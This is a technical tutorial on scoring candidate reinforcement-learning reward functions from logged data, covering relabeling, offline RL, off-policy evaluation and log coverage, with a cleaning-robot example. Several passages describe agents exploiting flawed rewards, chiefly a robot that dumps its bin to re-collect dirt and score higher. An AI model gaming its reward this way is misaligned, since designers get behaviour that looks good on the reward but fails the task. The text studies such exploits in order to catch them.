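# Scoring candidate reward functions from logged data with off-policy evaluation and reward relabeling

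## Why reward functions are scored from logged data

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. A reward function gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts the agent to make the total as high as possible. Much of what the agent does therefore depends on the reward function. Designers often have several candidate reward functions, but comparing them by reading is a poor way to predict how the resulting agents will behave.

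The direct way to test candidate reward functions is to train an agent on each one and watch what it does, but this is slow and can be very expensive. A cheaper way is to use records of past behaviour. The designer calculates the reward each candidate would have given at every recorded step, then uses these rewards to estimate how an agent trained on that candidate would behave.

### A cleaning robot and three candidate rewards

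The running example is a cleaning robot, adapted from the vacuum-cleaner world in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Suppose a room has three units of dirt, all within reach, and the robot works for ten steps. At each step it can collect one unit, wait, or empty its whole bin back onto the floor. The designer cares only about how clean the room is at the end, and uses this as the trusted measure for judging every candidate reward function.

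A few terms describe what happens in the room. The *state* is the situation at a given step: how much dirt lies on the floor, how much sits in the bin, how many steps remain. An *action* is what the robot does next. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some number γ between 0 and 1:

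G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. RL algorithms search for the policy with the highest expected return.

The table gives the undiscounted returns under three candidate reward functions for four ways of spending the ten steps. Candidate A gives +1 for each unit of dirt collected. Candidate B gives −1 at every step for each unit still on the floor. Candidate C is the same as A but also subtracts 1 for each unit dumped back out.

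| Behaviour | Dirt left at the end | Return under A | Return under B | Return under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all three units, then wait | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Collect three, dump, collect three, dump, collect two | 1 | 8 | −15 | 2 |
| Collect two units, then wait | 1 | 2 | −11 | 2 |
| Wait seven steps, then collect all three | 0 | 3 | −24 | 3 |

Under A, the policy in the second row scores much higher than the others, and it is the best possible policy for any γ below 1. It is also an *exploit*, meaning behaviour that earns a high candidate reward but does poorly on the trusted measure. The textbook chapter describes this trick and recommends giving points for clean squares at each time step, which is close to B. The University of Washington lecture slides *Agents* (2024) suggest a large penalty for dumping, which is the idea behind C. When the penalty for dumping equals the reward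 for collecting, as it does here, C's undiscounted return equals the dirt at the start minus the dirt at the end, so C ranks behaviours exactly as the trusted measure does.

The right policy scores highest under reward function B, but B scores a robot that leaves a unit behind (−11) above one that starts late and finishes the job (−24). An agent that falls short of the optimum could learn either behavior.

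Experts, not only beginners, make errors like the one in candidate A. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 expert practitioners chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for a small grid game in which an agent has to find water before it can eat. Of these experts, 53% wrote reward functions whose optimal policies departed from the task. They tended to set the reward for each state and action by judging it in isolation, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up. Candidate A likewise rewards collecting dirt, which is reasonable at any single step but goes wrong when the rewards are added up.

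### The design loop and its cost

Designers mostly discover such faults by writing a reward, training an agent and watching what it does, and then they revise the reward. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had set up a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until they were satisfied with the trained policy.

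Language models have since taken over much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which puts 14 published methods into one framework. It defines the task as finding the reward function R that maximises the expected value of F(𝒜(R)), where 𝒜 is the training procedure that turns a reward into a policy and F is the designer's trusted measure of that policy. A language model can write another R in moments, but running 𝒜 on it takes much more time and compute.

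One recorded round of Eureka shows why designers put up with training a policy on each candidate reward function. In Eureka, a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing the results. The task in this round was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the checks for coding errors. The researchers then trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the model a summary of how that function's components had changed during training, to use in writing the next version.

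The team could not have avoided training policies by comparing each candidate with a reward already known to be sensible. Across many such searches, they measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's hand-written one. The rank correlation between that distance and the trained policy's performance was negligible, at −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another.

BIRD's standard search has five rounds of eight candidates, so it trains 40 policies, each for a million steps (20 million on one group of tasks). For the main comparison, the team ran about 1,500 searches, which trained more than 50,000 policies and used about 2.2 billion language-model tokens. Searches on simple robot-arm tasks averaged about five hours on eight processor cores. On simulated humanoids, 93 searches took roughly 2,200 hours on H200 GPUs, or about a day of GPU time each. A search of this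 size is manageable for one designer with one simulated robot, but it may use more computation than necessary. CARD, a method that trains only four policies per search, did worse than the others, but by less than its tenfold reduction in training steps would suggest.

After training a policy, someone still has to look at how it behaves. Two of the researchers rated video clips of the trained policies. Of 67 clips of humanoids walking or crawling, nine scored above 75% of the benchmark's success threshold, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Another policy, for a robot arm that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. An estimate computed from logged data includes no video of the new policy, so a designer who relies on one can't make this check.

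Testing reward functions by training agents takes much longer when the environment is slow. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) worked with the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and tried to match GT Sophy, an agent that had already beaten top human players. One full training run for GT Sophy, about 1,500 epochs of 6,000 training steps, takes around ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, a filter selected five by comparing each with preferences collected earlier, and the researchers trained agents on those five. Twenty full-length runs would have taken two hundred days on that equipment.

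So the researchers cut each run to 300 epochs and used the full 1,500 only for the last round's reward. At GT Sophy's training speed, a short run takes about two days, so a single search still takes about forty days of machine time, not counting the final training. The researchers acknowledge that the short runs had probably not converged, but found them usually good enough to tell better agents from worse ones. All ten searches they ran produced an agent that stayed within limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three of those agents beat GT Sophy on average finishing place. When a language model's comments replaced those of the person watching the races, only three of ten searches produced an agent that stayed within the limits.

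A single search may not be enough, either. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran two automated methods ten times each on five simulated tasks, again with eight candidates per round. Averaged over the ten runs, the rewards from both methods did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. The methods did find good rewards on most tasks, but only by repeating the whole search and keeping the best result. At 40 policies per search, ten searches require about 400 training runs for one task.

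### What a log offers instead

Each of those runs leaves data behind, and so does any robot already at work. A *log* is a fixed set of recorded states, actions and next states. The *logging policy* is whatever policy, or mixture of policies, produced it: an earlier agent, a hand-written program, a person with a remote control. Why such a record stays useful when the reward changes is visible in the formula for the probability of a trajectory, given here in the notation of Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*:

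p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here d₀ is the probability of the starting state, and T is the probability that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state. No reward appears on the right-hand side, so if the designer swaps A for B, the probability of everything in the log stays the same. The swap matters because training on B would produce a different π, which would take the robot into different states.

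*Relabeling* replaces the rewards stored in the log with those that a candidate would have given. A logged step in which the robot collects one unit and leaves two on the floor gets a reward of +1 under candidates A and C, and −2 under B. Relabeling takes very little computation compared with a training run, and some systems already do it while agents train. For example, LaRes, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps a single store of experience for a population of agents and relabels it under every agent's reward.

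Relabeling alone scores only the behaviour in the log, but the designer wants to know what behaviour each candidate reward would produce. Two further techniques are supposed to help predict that behaviour and how good it would be. *Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) trains a policy from a fixed log with no new interaction. Researchers developed it for fields such as healthcare, education and driving, where letting an untrained agent experiment is dangerous or expensive. Running it on the log relabeled with A produces an offline-trained policy for A. *Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) then estimates how well that policy would do, using data that a different policy produced. If the log also records how clean the room was, the designer can estimate the trusted measure for each of the three offline-trained policies without switching the robot on.

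Both techniques run into *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the log and those a new policy would meet. Prudencio and colleagues explain that a policy that improves on the logging policy must sometimes act differently from it, in places where the data are sparse or missing. Small errors lead to unfamiliar states, where larger errors follow. An agent that trains online discovers that it has overrated an action by trying it and getting a lower reward than expected, but a fixed log doesn't allow this test. In the cleaning example, if the logging robot never emptied its bin, the rewards under A and C are equal at every logged step.

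The question is whether relabeling, offline RL and OPE can together predict the behavior of a *retrained agent*, the agent that full online training on a candidate reward function would produce. Researchers already use parts of this procedure. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) adapts one of the methods it compares, which originally estimated returns by running policies online, to use an OPE method that works from a fixed dataset. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a learned model fills in the rewards of a fixed dataset, a higher return may reflect the model's extrapolation to unfamiliar situations rather than improvement at the task.

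In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared reward models, which are reward functions learned from data, for a real robot arm. Running RL with every variant was impractical, so they scored the variants on 250 recorded episodes that people had graded for partial success, then trained the robot with only some of them, on three tasks. The offline scores predicted the training results only loosely. In one recorded episode, the robot failed to pour out a cup and the human grader gave it 0.4, but the unadapted reward model's score rose to 0.77. A version adapted with simulated failures was hardly more accurate on that episode, yet the robot trained with it succeeded at pouring in 60% of trials, against 35% with the unadapted model. The offline test only compared rewards with human grades, without offline training or OPE, so it is unknown how much those steps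 would have improved the predictions.

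## What the score has to predict

Standard off-policy evaluation (OPE) takes a fixed policy π and a fixed reward function R, and estimates J_R(π), the expected return of π under R. A designer choosing among reward functions needs to know how well a policy trained on each one would do on the trusted measure. This quantity is M(𝒜(R)), where 𝒜(R) is the policy that training on R produces and M(π) is the expected result of a policy π on the trusted measure. R affects this quantity only through the policy it produces.

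In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the designer's measure, which they call fitness, from the agent's reward. They used an early version of the hunger-and-thirst game that Booth and colleagues later gave to experts. Fitness rises by one at each step when the agent is not hungry. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and ran learning agents for 75,000 steps under each. Many of these rewards led to higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The most useful reward for a particular agent can therefore differ from the trusted measure.

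### Three steps from a reward to a score

To score candidate R_k from a log D, the designer takes three steps:

1. Relabel the log with R_k. Call the result D_k.
2. Obtain a policy: run offline RL on D_k, which gives the offline-trained policy π̂_k.
3. Estimate that policy's value: apply OPE to the log with the trusted measure in place of the reward. The result, Ŝ_k, is an estimate of M(π̂_k).

The log therefore contains two sets of numbers, the candidate's rewards for training and the trusted measure for estimation. For the cleaning robot, the trusted measure is zero at every step except the last, when it is minus the number of units of dirt on the floor.

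Tang and Wiens (2021) describe the last two steps for hospital data in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They split the log in two, train policies on one part and estimate their values on the other, so that no policy is scored on the records it was trained on. Their policies differ in training settings and share one reward, but the same method works when the rewards differ. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a similar approach for Pinterest's recommender system. A weight α sets how much each of two outcomes counts, and each value of α gives a different policy. The researchers estimate both outcomes for every policy on the same held-out log and subtract the production policy's estimates.

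Checking how well each candidate agrees with the trusted measure on the logged data does not replace the second step. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward with low error on the data may still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training moves the policy away from those data. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing how a learned reward and the true reward rank a set of trajectories, because training policies in its environments takes too many resources. Its stated aim, however, is to produce aligned reward functions rather than ones that can train policies.

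### Why a candidate's own return is no guide

Suppose the designer doubles candidate C, so that the robot gets +2 for each unit collected and −2 for each unit dumped. Collecting all three units and then waiting now earns 6 instead of 3. Every other return also doubles, so the best policy stays the same and the floor ends up just as clean. But a designer who ranked candidates by estimated return, using each candidate's own rewards, would put the doubled version above the original and a version multiplied by a hundred above both.

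Like scaling, *potential shaping* changes the returns without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. In a discounted task with no end, these additions cancel along the trajectory and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. The designer can therefore choose Φ to raise or lower a candidate's returns at will.

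Ranking the three original candidates by the return of each one's own best policy (8 for A, 3 for C and −3 for B) puts A first, even though A's policy is the only one that leaves dirt on the floor.

These results concern optimal policies, but a real training run can be sensitive to the scale of the reward. Booth and colleagues, for instance, suspected that large rewards combined with a high learning rate would make training less likely to converge. If so, the doubled reward should get a different score, because it produces a different policy.

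Standardising the returns removes the problem of scale, but the resulting score measures something different. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) estimates the returns of a known good policy and a known bad one under every candidate, then ranks the candidates by how clearly the standardised returns separate the two. Candidate A could pass this test because it gives 3 to the robot that finishes the job and 2 to the robot that stops one unit short, and neither robot ever empties its bin.

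### Choosing the trusted measure

The designer has to settle on the trusted measure before seeing any scores, and the log must either record it or contain enough data to calculate it. The measure need not be easy for an algorithm to learn from. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), the target is the total quality of a person's toothbrushing over the study. The researchers subtract a cost term from the reward because their algorithm has to be simple and may do better on the target with the altered reward. They still judge the algorithm by total brushing quality.

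A measure used to score candidate rewards can favor a candidate it overlaps with. *medR* (2026), a method for designing rewards for medical treatment, selects rewards before training by three criteria: survival, confidence and competence. Its researchers acknowledge that rewards built directly from patient outcomes score well on survival by definition, and they look for a balance across all three criteria. A designer who uses several criteria must decide in advance how much of one to give up for another. Otherwise, the choice of weights moves from the reward to the measure.

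A trusted measure can also be exploited. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two hand-written policies that made simulated humanoids hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These policies scored about as well as the best trained policies on the benchmark's walking and crawling rewards, so predicting such a score accurately would not help someone who wants a robot to walk.

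Sometimes no trusted measure can be computed from the log. The designer can then compare the policies' predicted behaviours. OPE can estimate the expected total of any quantity calculated from logged states and actions. For example, if each step on which the robot empties its bin is given a 1 and every other step a 0, the estimate is the expected number of times the robot empties its bin per episode. Collisions, idle time and energy use could be estimated the same way. A person then judges which policy's predicted behaviour is preferable, or reviews the action each policy would choose in logged situations.

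People can also grade the recorded episodes, which gives OPE a measure of their judgement to use, but this works only if they can see what matters. In the same benchmark, ratings of whether a policy had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on tasks assisting a patient and 0.26 on humanoids. Contact force and forward speed are hard to judge from video. The two raters agreed fairly well on completion (0.83) and less well on whether the movement looked natural (0.54). These figures are rough because there were only two raters.

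### Two gaps between the score and the outcome

Write π_k for the agent retrained on R_k. The error in the score is then the sum of two gaps:

Ŝ_k − M(π_k) = [Ŝ_k − M(π̂_k)] + [M(π̂_k) − M(π_k)]

The first bracket is the error in estimating the offline-trained policy. The second is the difference between that policy and the retrained agent. Suppose OPE predicts that the offline-trained policy will remove 2.5 units of dirt, but it would actually remove 2.0, and the retrained agent would remove 2.8. The first bracket is +0.5 and the second is −0.8, so the total error is −0.3. A score can look accurate because two larger errors partly cancel, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel for the next candidate.

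OPE research addresses the first gap. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) supplies between 10 and 96 ready-made policies for each task and finds each one's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. Some of the policies come from offline RL and others from online training, but the benchmark never compares policies that the two kinds of training produce from the same reward. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) also starts with finished policies, and the task is to choose among 256 of them.

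That is reasonable for the uses these researchers have in mind. A hospital that selects a treatment policy from its records intends to use that policy, so there is no second gap. The second gap appears when the offline-trained policy is used as a proxy for an agent that will learn from scratch. If the cleaning robot's log contains no dumping, offline RL on candidate A will probably produce a robot that collects three units and stops, and OPE may value that robot correctly. The first gap would then be zero, but an agent trained online on A could still discover the dumping trick and leave dirt on the floor.

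### One reward, many outcomes

Even the true value M(π_k) varies with the training algorithm and its settings, the length of training, and the random seed, which fixes the agent's initial weights and random choices. Each reward function therefore has a distribution of outcomes. A designer who will train one agent and deploy it should care about the poor end of that distribution as well as its average.

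Booth and colleagues tested how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the training setup. They took 5,196 reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst game and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They then changed one setting, trained again and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, so the two rankings ordered only about 54% of pairs the same way. Other changes of discount factor gave 0.04 and 0.12, and a change of learning rate gave 0.11.

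One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, the average number of steps without hunger was between about 87,000 and 102,000 when γ was 0.8, and between about 5,000 and 20,000 when γ was 0.99.

The ranking of rewards also depended on the algorithm. The researchers trained agents on 107 rewards written by the experts, using four algorithms. The two most similar rankings had a tau of 0.25, and the other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Experts often ended up with a reward that suited their own setup. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of those algorithms, agents trained on one expert's discarded reward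 scored an average of 138,092, compared with 1,031 for agents trained on the submitted reward.

The evidence comes from one small game, and the scores add up performance over all of training, so they favor fast learning as well as a good final policy. Rankings of final policies might agree more. A stronger learner can also narrow the differences between rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest training setup for its simpler tasks because a stronger one solved several of them under almost any reasonable reward. Still, a score means little unless the designer says which training setup's results it is meant to predict. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, much like the division here between trusted measure and candidate reward.

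Gleave and colleagues object to judging a reward by the policy trained on it, because a good reward scores badly when training fails. But a designer committed to one training setup has good reason to choose another reward in that case. Their other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a score from one environment can miss errors in the reward that matter in another. Suppose people prefer outcome X to Y and Y to Z, but the reward ranks X first, Z second and Y third. The agent correctly goes to X when it is available, but goes to Z instead of Y when it isn't.

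### Forecasting, ranking and rejecting

How accurate the score must be depends on its use. An absolute forecast, such as whether a new robot would leave less dirt than the current one, needs a small total error. A ranking needs only the right order, which an error that affects all candidates equally doesn't change. Rejecting the worst candidates requires even less accuracy, because mistakes in ordering the rest don't matter yet. Tang and Wiens discard weak policies this way, using an estimator that needs little computation, and apply a more accurate but more computationally intensive one only to the rest.

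Researchers measure the quality of a ranking in two main ways. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, is the ordinary correlation between the estimated ranks and the true ranks. With n candidates and no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. *Regret@k* is the true value of the best candidate overall minus the true value of the best among the k with the highest scores. It shows what the designer loses by running real training on only those k.

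In this invented example, the trusted measure is the percentage of floor left clean, and the true value is the average over retrained agents.

| Candidate | Score | True value | Rank by score | True rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 85 | 80 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 75 | 70 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Regret@1 is 90 − 80 = 10, because candidate 2 has the highest score. Regret@2 is also 10, and regret@3 is zero, so the designer could safely reject candidates 4 and 5. Subtracting 30 from every score would raise the average absolute error from 10 points to 28 but leave the rank correlation and the regrets unchanged.

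Now suppose the scores put the first four candidates in the right order but place candidate 5, whose agent has found an exploit, at the top. Rank correlation falls to 0 and regret@1 rises to 70, but regret@2 is 0 because training agents on the top two would expose the exploit and identify the best candidate. A designer who can do two real training runs would do better with these scores than with those in the table, despite the lower correlation.

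The ranking method should therefore suit the decision. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) found that ranking policies by a cautious lower bound on their value, a common choice where safety matters, did not always reduce regret. They instead estimate a range of plausible values for each policy and choose the ranking that does best on average for the designer's purpose. Like Fu and colleagues, they judge a ranking by the true values of the policies they are given. A ranking of reward functions has to be judged by the true values of the agents retrained on them, so a low regret@k in OPE research covers only the first gap.

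## Preparing and relabeling the log

Relabeling requires the logged states to include every variable that any candidate reward function or the trusted measure uses. For each step, the log must also include the action, the next state, an episode number, a step number, the probability with which the logging policy chose the action, and whether the episode ended there and, if so, why.

### Relabeling a four-step episode

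Suppose the cleaning robot's log contains a four-step episode in which the robot collects two units of dirt, empties its bin onto the floor, and collects one unit again. Running each candidate's code on every row gives the rewards in the last three columns.

| Step | Action | Dirt on floor before | Dirt on floor after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
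| 2 | Collect | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Empty the bin | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | Collect | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 3 | −8 | 1 |

If the log had kept only the rewards from A (1, 1, 0 and 1), nobody could work out the other two columns. The zero at step 3 might mean that the robot waited, and then the totals would be −4 under B and 3 under C.

Timing errors are harder to notice. Candidate B counts the dirt left after each action, so code that reads the count before the action gives −9 instead of −8. Running the reward function used during logging on the log and comparing the results with the stored rewards catches many such mistakes. A mismatch points to a missing variable, a shift of one step, or a changed version of the code.

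Some rewards depend on earlier steps in the episode. For example, a fourth candidate could give +1 only when the floor becomes cleaner than at any earlier point in the episode. It would give 1, 1, 0 and 0 here. Steps 1 and 4 start from the same floor and the same empty bin but get different rewards, so a log of shuffled single steps isn't enough to compute this reward. Instead, the designer can go through each episode in order and add the lowest dirt count so far to the state. The agent needs that number too, because otherwise it can't tell when collecting dirt will earn a reward.

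### Action probabilities and endings

Importance sampling (IS), one of the main OPE methods, compares how likely the new policy and the logging policy are to take each logged action. The logging policy's probability is easy to save when the action is taken, but if it isn't saved, it has to be estimated later, which adds error.

Logs often mix data from several policies. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, treat them as one average policy:

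π̄(a|s) = Σₖ ρₖ πₖ(a|s)

where ρₖ is the share of the data that policy k produced. Suppose half the data come from a robot that never empties its bin and half from one that does so 10% of the time in a certain state. The average is 5%, so the log can support an estimate for a policy that empties the bin there. Computing the average requires the probability that every logging policy would have given to each recorded action, including policies that weren't running at the time. The designer should therefore save the policies as well as the numbers. For single decisions, Kallus and colleagues prove that the best estimator in a broad class needs only this average, and that knowing which policy produced each record can't reduce the variance further. They extend the result to longer sequences.

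Episode endings need similar care. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for RL environments, distinguishes *termination*, where the episode ends because of the state the agent has reached, from *truncation*, where it ends because of a time limit. Many RL algorithms estimate the value of a step as r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The estimate is just r after a termination, because nothing follows, but it should keep the second term after a truncation, because the agent could have continued.

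The cleaning robot's ten-step limit is part of its task and counts as a termination. But suppose the four-step episode above is short only because the recorder stopped, and the robot went on to collect the last two units. With γ = 0.9, the value of step 4 is 2.71 under A and −2.9 under B. If the log marks step 4 as a termination, the algorithm uses 1 and −2 instead. This makes the step look worse than it is under A and better than it is under B, where leaving dirt behind now seems to bring no further penalty. The reverse error occurs if a robot falls down the stairs and the log marks this as a time limit. The algorithm then gives the robot credit for cleaning it can no longer do.

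*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that keeping the second term at time limits can significantly improve an agent's performance. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found the same for two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes often reach the limit, and notes that researchers often don't document this choice. The correction also needs the true final state, so the estimate will be wrong again if the logging software stores the first state of the next episode instead.

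### When a learned model supplies the reward

A learned reward model outputs a number for any step, including steps unlike its training data. If the model is a candidate, its output is the reward by definition, mistakes included. The designer should relabel the log with the unaltered output, because the goal is to predict the behavior of an agent trained online, which would learn from those mistakes. If the model instead estimates a trusted measure for the part of the log that people haven't graded, its mistakes distort the standard for judging every candidate.

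In the second case, the designer can lower the model's output where it has little support. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* uses

r̃(s,a) = max(0, r̂(s,a) − α·σ(s,a))

where r̂ is the model's prediction, σ measures how poorly the labeled steps cover (s,a), and α sets the size of the penalty. In the simplest version, where the model learns a separate number for each state and action, a pair with n labels has σ = 1/√(n+1). That is 0.1 after 99 labels and 1 with none. If the true reward is a linear function of known features and never negative, then with high probability r̃ is never too high, and is too low by at most 2ασ. A neural network trained on camera images has no such guarantee. The penalty can also hide good behaviour that nobody has graded, so the designer should check whether the candidates' ranking changes with α.

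### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

A perfectly relabeled log may still say little about a candidate if it lacks the states and actions that the candidate's policy would visit. The usual definition of *coverage* compares two frequencies. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its steps on which policy π is in state s and takes action a, usually with later steps discounted, and let μ(s,a) be the same share in the data. Then

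C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

and the log covers π if C^π is finite, and covers it well if C^π is small. A value of 1 means that the data have the same distribution as the policy's own behaviour. Under candidate A, the dumping policy empties the bin on two steps out of ten. If the log contains that action on one step in a thousand, C^π is at least 200, counting all steps equally. If the log never contains it, C^π is infinite.

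Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use C*, the value of C^π for an optimal policy. They analyse a pessimistic offline method, which assigns low value to actions with little support in the data. Unless the data are almost entirely expert behaviour, their bound on how much worse the method's policy is than the best one grows with √(C*/N), where N is the number of logged steps. A log with four times the C* therefore needs four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

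Older analyses required a bound on C^π for every policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the one-policy condition substantially weaker, because covering all policies requires a highly exploratory log. For example, a log from one skilled robot may cover the best policy well but not cover most others at all.

When there is only one reward, the log may only need to cover one good policy. But each candidate has its own best policy, so a designer comparing forty candidates needs a log that covers up to forty policies, including those that exploit a faulty reward. If a language model will write more candidates after seeing the first results, their best policies aren't known in advance, so the log must cover every possible policy to be safe. Uneven coverage also biases the comparison, since a candidate can get a low score either because its policy is bad or because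 offline training had too little data to find a good one.

### Auditing the log

Before training anything, the designer can count how often each action occurs in each state, or in each group of similar states if the states are continuous. Totals over the whole log can be misleading, because a thousand bin-emptying steps could all have occurred when the bin was already empty.

It is also useful to check the share of logged actions whose probability was near the logging policy's minimum. If the cleaning robot takes its preferred action with probability 0.94 and each of the other two with probability 0.03, about 6% of the logged actions should be exploratory. A much lower share suggests that exploration was switched off for part of the time or that the recorded probabilities are wrong. Even with the expected share, the log may not contain a particular long sequence of actions. If this robot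 always prefers to collect when there is dirt and to wait when there isn't, it performs the complete dumping trick, eight collections and two dumps in the right order, about once in 1,800 episodes. A log of 1,000 episodes would contain about 300 attempts to empty the bin but probably no complete trick.

Counting the distinct logging policies also helps. Fifty saved versions of one agent add many rows, but they add little coverage if they choose the same actions in the same states.

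Once a candidate's policy exists, more direct audits are possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the average distance from the policy's actions to the nearest logged actions and, for real systems, advises comparing actions taken in similar states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to tell logged steps from steps the policy would take in a learned model of the environment, then converts the classifier's output into estimates of d^π/μ. By default, this second audit requires an effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information) of at least 200 at every step and a 99th-percentile ratio of at most 30. In the paper's worked example, 5,000 episodes of random movement on a 10-by-10 grid fail, with an effective sample size of 74 and a ratio of 115. Adding 200 episodes from the trained policy, with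 some random actions mixed in, raises the effective sample size to 312 and lowers the ratio to 21, so the log passes.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* presents these thresholds as practical defaults rather than theoretical limits. The audit also relies on a learned model to predict which states the policy will visit. That model is least reliable where the log has little data, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

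### Collecting data before the rewards exist

A designer who can still collect data can aim for coverage directly. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for environments with finite numbers of states and actions and a fixed episode length. For each state and each step of the episode, the method trains policies with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It then collects the log by running policies drawn at random from the whole set. The designer can use the log to estimate how the environment responds to each action, and a planning algorithm can use this estimate with any reward.

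In the resulting log, the ratio of any policy's visits to the log's visits is below 2SAH, except in states that every policy reaches too rarely to matter. With high probability, the designer can then compute policies whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, for any number of reward functions with values between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds even if the designer writes each reward after seeing the results of earlier ones, as designers normally do. A candidate with a very large penalty has to be scaled down to fit the range, so it needs a smaller ε.

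When ε is small, the method needs episodes in proportion to H⁵S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Other researchers later reduced H⁵ to H³, and Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no method can do better when the environment's behaviour may change from step to step. Learning a good policy for one known reward takes about H³SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every reward multiplies the number of episodes by S, the number of states. The extra factor is unavoidable because a reward could always depend on the state the log covers worst.

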